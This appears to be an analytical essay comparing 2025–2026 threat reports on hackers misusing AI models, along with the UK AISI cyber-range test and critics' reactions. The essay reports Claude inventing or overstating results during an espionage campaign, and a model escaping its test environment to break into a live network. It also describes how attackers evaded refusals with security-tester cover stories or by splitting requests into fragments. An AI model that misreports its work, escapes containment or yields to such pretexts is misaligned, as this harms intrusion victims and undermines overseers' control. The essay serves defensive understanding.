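Hutchins's broadest claim, made in the interview, was that LLMs "can't truly think or reason". He said their simulated reasoning "caps out at a certain level", probably before they can replace a human operator. Scholes wrote more bluntly that "LLMs can't reason or plan" and that autonomous attacks still need human direction.

By December 2026 this claim looked much weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that followed many recommended security practices and, unlike AISI's earlier test networks, had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it without human help. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of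 its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its medians were 15.4 hours and $168.

The task required a good deal of planning. Zorz (2026) explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models began with access to the network but no login for the company's Windows domains. AISI told them only what to obtain, which was a scrambled form of the password for the research division's main administrator account. AISI wrote that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. It makes no difference to the network's owner whether this reasoning is simulated, as Hutchins might still say.

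There is also little sign of a ceiling so far. By April 2026, one model had become the first to complete an easier AISI test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI had previously estimated eight months.

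An important caveat is that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. For technical reasons, AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply to another article by Hutchins, lists Credential Guard first among the basic defences that both writers endorse. It also accuses Hutchins of accepting CrowdStrike's figures on how fast intruders move while rejecting its figure for AI-enabled activity, which came from the same data.

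The test makes Gee's and Hutchins's advice to "do the basics" less reassuring than it was in November 2025, but it did not show that the advice is useless. Hutchins's point that models tend to produce well-known, easily detected techniques may also be going out of date. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. The challenges covered network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion, but the total does not separate evasion from the other skills.

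None of this makes the 2025 samples any better. GPT-6.2 Astra did not exist when PROMPTFLUX's developer was experimenting with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Zero Energy test involved an agent, not LLM-querying malware, so its result is more relevant to the agent tools that attackers adopted in 2026. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also reports that a test led to a real intrusion in July 2026, when an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

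How soon criminals will have such abilities is less clear. Hutchins said criminals lack the money, computing power and researchers to build models like these, and would get them only if AI companies handed them over. The public versions come with safeguards, which AISI's test did not measure. Criminals could also wait for models that anyone can download and modify. Such models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests in 2025, and the gap later narrowed. But AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the more recent jumps in ability.

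## How the report compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, also report on how criminals and spies misuse their models. Three of these reports came out between August and November 2025, and they are based on different evidence from Google's. An AI company can see what a customer asks its model to do, but often can't see what happens to a victim afterwards. GTIG had similar records from Gemini accounts, and it also had the malware itself.

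### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, opens with a criminal Anthropic labelled GTG-2002. The criminal used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code from the command line, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic counted at least 17 potential victims in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and religious institutions.

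The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions containing preferred attack methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped extract passwords from networks and disguised a hacking tool so that Windows Defender would not recognise it. It then sorted the stolen files, calculated ransoms from the victims' financial records and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic wrote in one passage that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

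Anthropic wrote that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions. But it described Claude's role in the break-ins as "real-time assistance" and "guidance", so it isn't clear how much Claude did alone. The instructions and ransom notes that illustrate the case are simulations, not the originals.

Other cases in the report involve AI-assisted malware of the older kind. A seller in the UK offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written the encryption without Claude. A Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic thought the uploads, from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, might indicate active use. The developer might also have uploaded the program to check whether antivirus products caught it, as PROMPTFLUX's developer seems to have done.

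The extortion case weakens Rik Ferguson's claim that Google's findings were the first to show AI operating inside the kill chain. More than two months earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Code working inside victims' networks. PROMPTSTEAL was different because the malware itself queried the model, with no hacker directing it at the time.

### OpenAI's more modest findings

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) came out in October, a month before Google announced a new phase, and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In the hacking cases it described, OpenAI found that hackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working. It reported "no evidence of new tactics" and no sign that its models had given them novel offensive capabilities.

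In one case, a Russian-speaking developer wanted help with password-stealing malware. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for components, such as code to read the passwords saved in a browser, and probably assembled them elsewhere. In another, Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to write polite phishing emails and repair their tools. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. OpenAI considered them competent but unsophisticated, noting that they discussed encryption in detail but used a simple fixed key.

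The third group wrote in Korean, and its activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign. It declined to attribute the accounts to North Korea, although the signs were consistent with a North Korean link.

Google's and OpenAI's conclusions are compatible. OpenAI described people who used a chatbot as an assistant, and GTIG drew much the same conclusion about most such users of Gemini. GTIG based its claim of a new phase on malware that queries LLMs, which none of OpenAI's three hacking cases involved. OpenAI's finding is also limited in scope, because the company could judge what ChatGPT had supplied but, as it acknowledged, could not independently verify what the hackers did outside its platform.

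### GTG-1002, the espionage campaign

Eight days after Google's report, Anthropic made a bolder claim than Google or OpenAI had. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

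The group built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. The framework connected Claude to ordinary open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it to break in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided when Claude could use stolen passwords and which data to take.

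Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the 80 to 90 percent figure. It cited the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, and treated a rate of several operations per second as proof of autonomy. That rate rules out a person typing every request, but it doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made, because the attackers' own software kept track of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. The figure also measures the amount of work, so it gives little weight to steps like approving a break-in, which takes a few minutes but is required for the break-in to happen.

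Claude was also unreliable. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which is hard to reconcile with its description of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Recorded Future's level 4, which still involves a human, seems a fairer description.

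### The four reports side by side

The following comparison is not taken from any commentator. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it covers the hacking and malware cases but not the findings on scams or propaganda.

| Report | What the company observed | What AI did | What outsiders could check | Main limits the company stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Claude accounts and criminals' advertisements | Helped run an extortion campaign and wrote malware | The ransomware seller's advertisements and contact details, but not the extortion case | Its evidence covers only Claude, and it called the 17 extortion victims potential |
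| OpenAI, October 2025 | ChatGPT accounts | Wrote phishing emails and pieces of code | Published research on two of the three groups | It found no novel capabilities and could not verify activity elsewhere |
| GTIG, November 2025 | Malware samples and Gemini accounts | Wrote commands for malware as it ran, and assisted hackers | Malware files, and CERT-UA's separate account of PROMPTSTEAL | LLM-querying malware was nascent, and PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a device |
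| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude accounts | Carried out most steps of an espionage campaign | Very little, since it named no victims or tools and gave no indicators | Few intrusions succeeded, Claude invented results, and people approved key steps |

All three companies found that hackers could get around a model's refusals by changing the context. GTG-1002's operators posed as security testers, much as the China-linked hacker in Google's report posed as a competitor in a hacking contest. OpenAI's Russian-speaking developer asked for parts that looked harmless. Because all three companies reported it, this is one of the better-supported findings in the reports, even though outsiders could not inspect the conversations.

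### Whether Google published indicators

Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as file hashes and server addresses, that let others detect or verify an attack. Google published a few, but they are easy to miss. In the PDF edition of its report, the table of five malware families links to five VirusTotal pages. Each page's address contains a hash that identifies a file, so researchers could find the files and test Google's description of them. Google also printed PROMPTSTEAL's two prompts, which defenders could search for.

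This set was incomplete. The report has no separate list of indicators and gives no addresses for the attackers' control servers. Five files are also few for five families, since GTIG described several variants of PROMPTFLUX alone. Google shared more with its February 2026 update, making indicators available to registered users, according to iAfrica.

Outsiders could check PROMPTSTEAL most thoroughly because CERT-UA had published an alert about it on 17 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) named three variants of the malware in its story on the alert. SOC Prime, which sells attack-detection tools, offered to turn the alert's indicators into searches that companies could run on their own systems. This evidence came from the country under attack and did not depend on Google's account.

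OpenAI had similar outside support for its findings on a Chinese-speaking group. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had been tracking overlapping activity, and someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address also used to register a ChatGPT account. The Stack quoted Volexity as concluding with "a high degree of confidence" that the hackers used LLMs. Volexity lacked OpenAI's account data but had seen the attacks, which OpenAI had not, and it based its conclusion partly on the hackers' "nonsensical decisions" and the speed and variety of their campaigns.

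### The reception of Anthropic's November report

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 more harshly than Google's report on malware, mainly because it gave them so little to examine. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected to the lack of indicators. Beaumont also argued that the attackers were not inventing anything new. The security professional Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt". In The Stack, the consultant Kostas T summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value".

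An offensive security specialist known as djnn made the most useful criticism, listing things such a report normally contains, such as domain names, file hashes, the attackers' tools and advice on spotting the attack. Anthropic's report contained almost none of this. It gave the types of tool used but not their names, so a company that feared it was a target could not use the report to check its network.

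Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more specifics. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared indicators privately and that the operation still needed people. He also told CyberScoop that he could not reveal all the evidence pointing to China.

Private sharing is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Anthropic left defenders unprotected, at least for those who received the indicators, but not to the complaint that nobody else could verify the story. Anthropic could have named the open-source tools and explained its 80 to 90 percent figure without exposing victims or sources.

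Some of the other objections are weaker. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers "90% of what they want" when other users get flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. But Anthropic's figure measured Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. The attackers got hallucinations too, and most of their targets apparently escaped. The researcher The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Whatever the reason, Google and OpenAI had also reported Chinese hackers using Gemini and ChatGPT, so this part of Anthropic's account is not unusual.

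Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models "out of existence". Meta released open models, so LeCun also had an interest in the matter. In its report, Anthropic called for better safeguards and more sharing of information about threats, but did not propose restrictions on open models. LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't help establish what Claude did.

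Academics were more divided on what was new. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the attacks were "trivial" but that it was new for AI to largely direct them. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professional and professor at the University of St. Gallen, saw "a hybrid model" under human direction. She doubted the 90 percent figure because linking the stages of a complex attack without human checks was still difficult.

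That difficulty has since shrunk greatly, as the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne had warned at the time, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, that even if AI-enabled hacking was still "lame", defenders would be foolish to assume it would stay that way. But what models could do in late 2026 is not evidence of how much Claude did by itself in September 2025.

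### Which objections also apply to Google

The complaint about missing indicators applies to only part of Google's report. Researchers could examine the malware, but they had to rely on Google's account of what hackers had asked Gemini. For example, Google did not publish the server address and encryption key that an Iranian group had exposed to Gemini. The report did use established group names, such as APT41 and MuddyWater, so readers could connect its findings with earlier research. Anthropic's GTG-1002 was a new label not linked to any known group.

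Beaumont's point about familiar techniques applies to both companies' reports. PROMPTSTEAL ran ordinary Windows commands, and GTG-1002 used ordinary hacking tools. In both cases, how the attackers used a model was new, and Wilkes made the same argument for the significance of Anthropic's case. Beaumont's objection therefore weakens claims of powerful new attacks, but not the narrower claim that attackers had found a new use for AI.

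Card's charge of marketing could apply to Google too, since it also sells products to defenders. Anthropic argued in its report that the abilities attackers had exploited also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". The charge weakens Google's malware findings less, because researchers can test the files whatever Google's motives were. The dispute over autonomy hardly applies to Google, because GTIG gave no percentage for AI's share of an attack and its exaggeration was about malware changing its behaviour while running.

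### Direct comparisons by commentators

Few commentators compared the companies' reports directly. CivAI did so in *Google found real examples of AI-powered malware*, treating Anthropic's August report as an example of AI making attacks easier and Google's as evidence that attackers were building AI into the malware itself. This describes well what PROMPTSTEAL added, but it understates Claude Code's role in GTG-2002, which went far beyond helping to write malware.

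The Stack compared Anthropic's November report unfavourably with Volexity's, which included indicators, and OpenAI's, which sorted hackers' behaviour into standard categories. The comparison was too generous to OpenAI. The categories came from what OpenAI called the "LLM ATT&CK Framework", though The Stack attributed them to MITRE's catalogue, and they describe general activities, such as writing phishing emails, that a defender can't search a network for. OpenAI, too, had shared its indicators with industry partners instead of printing them with its hacking cases. Its report was easier to trust mainly because the company claimed less and because other companies had published evidence about two of the groups.

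CyberScoop compared GTG-1002, Anthropic's espionage case, with a framework NYU researchers had built to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The NYU project also produced PROMPTLOCK, so PROMPTLOCK is the entry in Google's table that most resembles Anthropic's case.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), answered some of the criticism. It names malware families, gives some of the criminals' aliases and domains, and has a section headed "Indicators of compromise". Anthropic also considered its attribution of the main espionage case, GTG-20006, consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group, and noted that Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July.

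Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's methods had since spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. The company chose its most notable cases, so this doesn't show how common such attacks were. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

GTG-20006 also came closer than PROMPTFLUX to the self-rewriting malware described in 2025 headlines. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. PROMPTFLUX had no such check, which was one of Marcus Hutchins's main objections to it. The agents rewrote the malware before the attackers sent it to a victim, so defenders who watched their networks for unexpected requests to an AI service, as several vendors had advised in 2025, would not have seen the rewriting.
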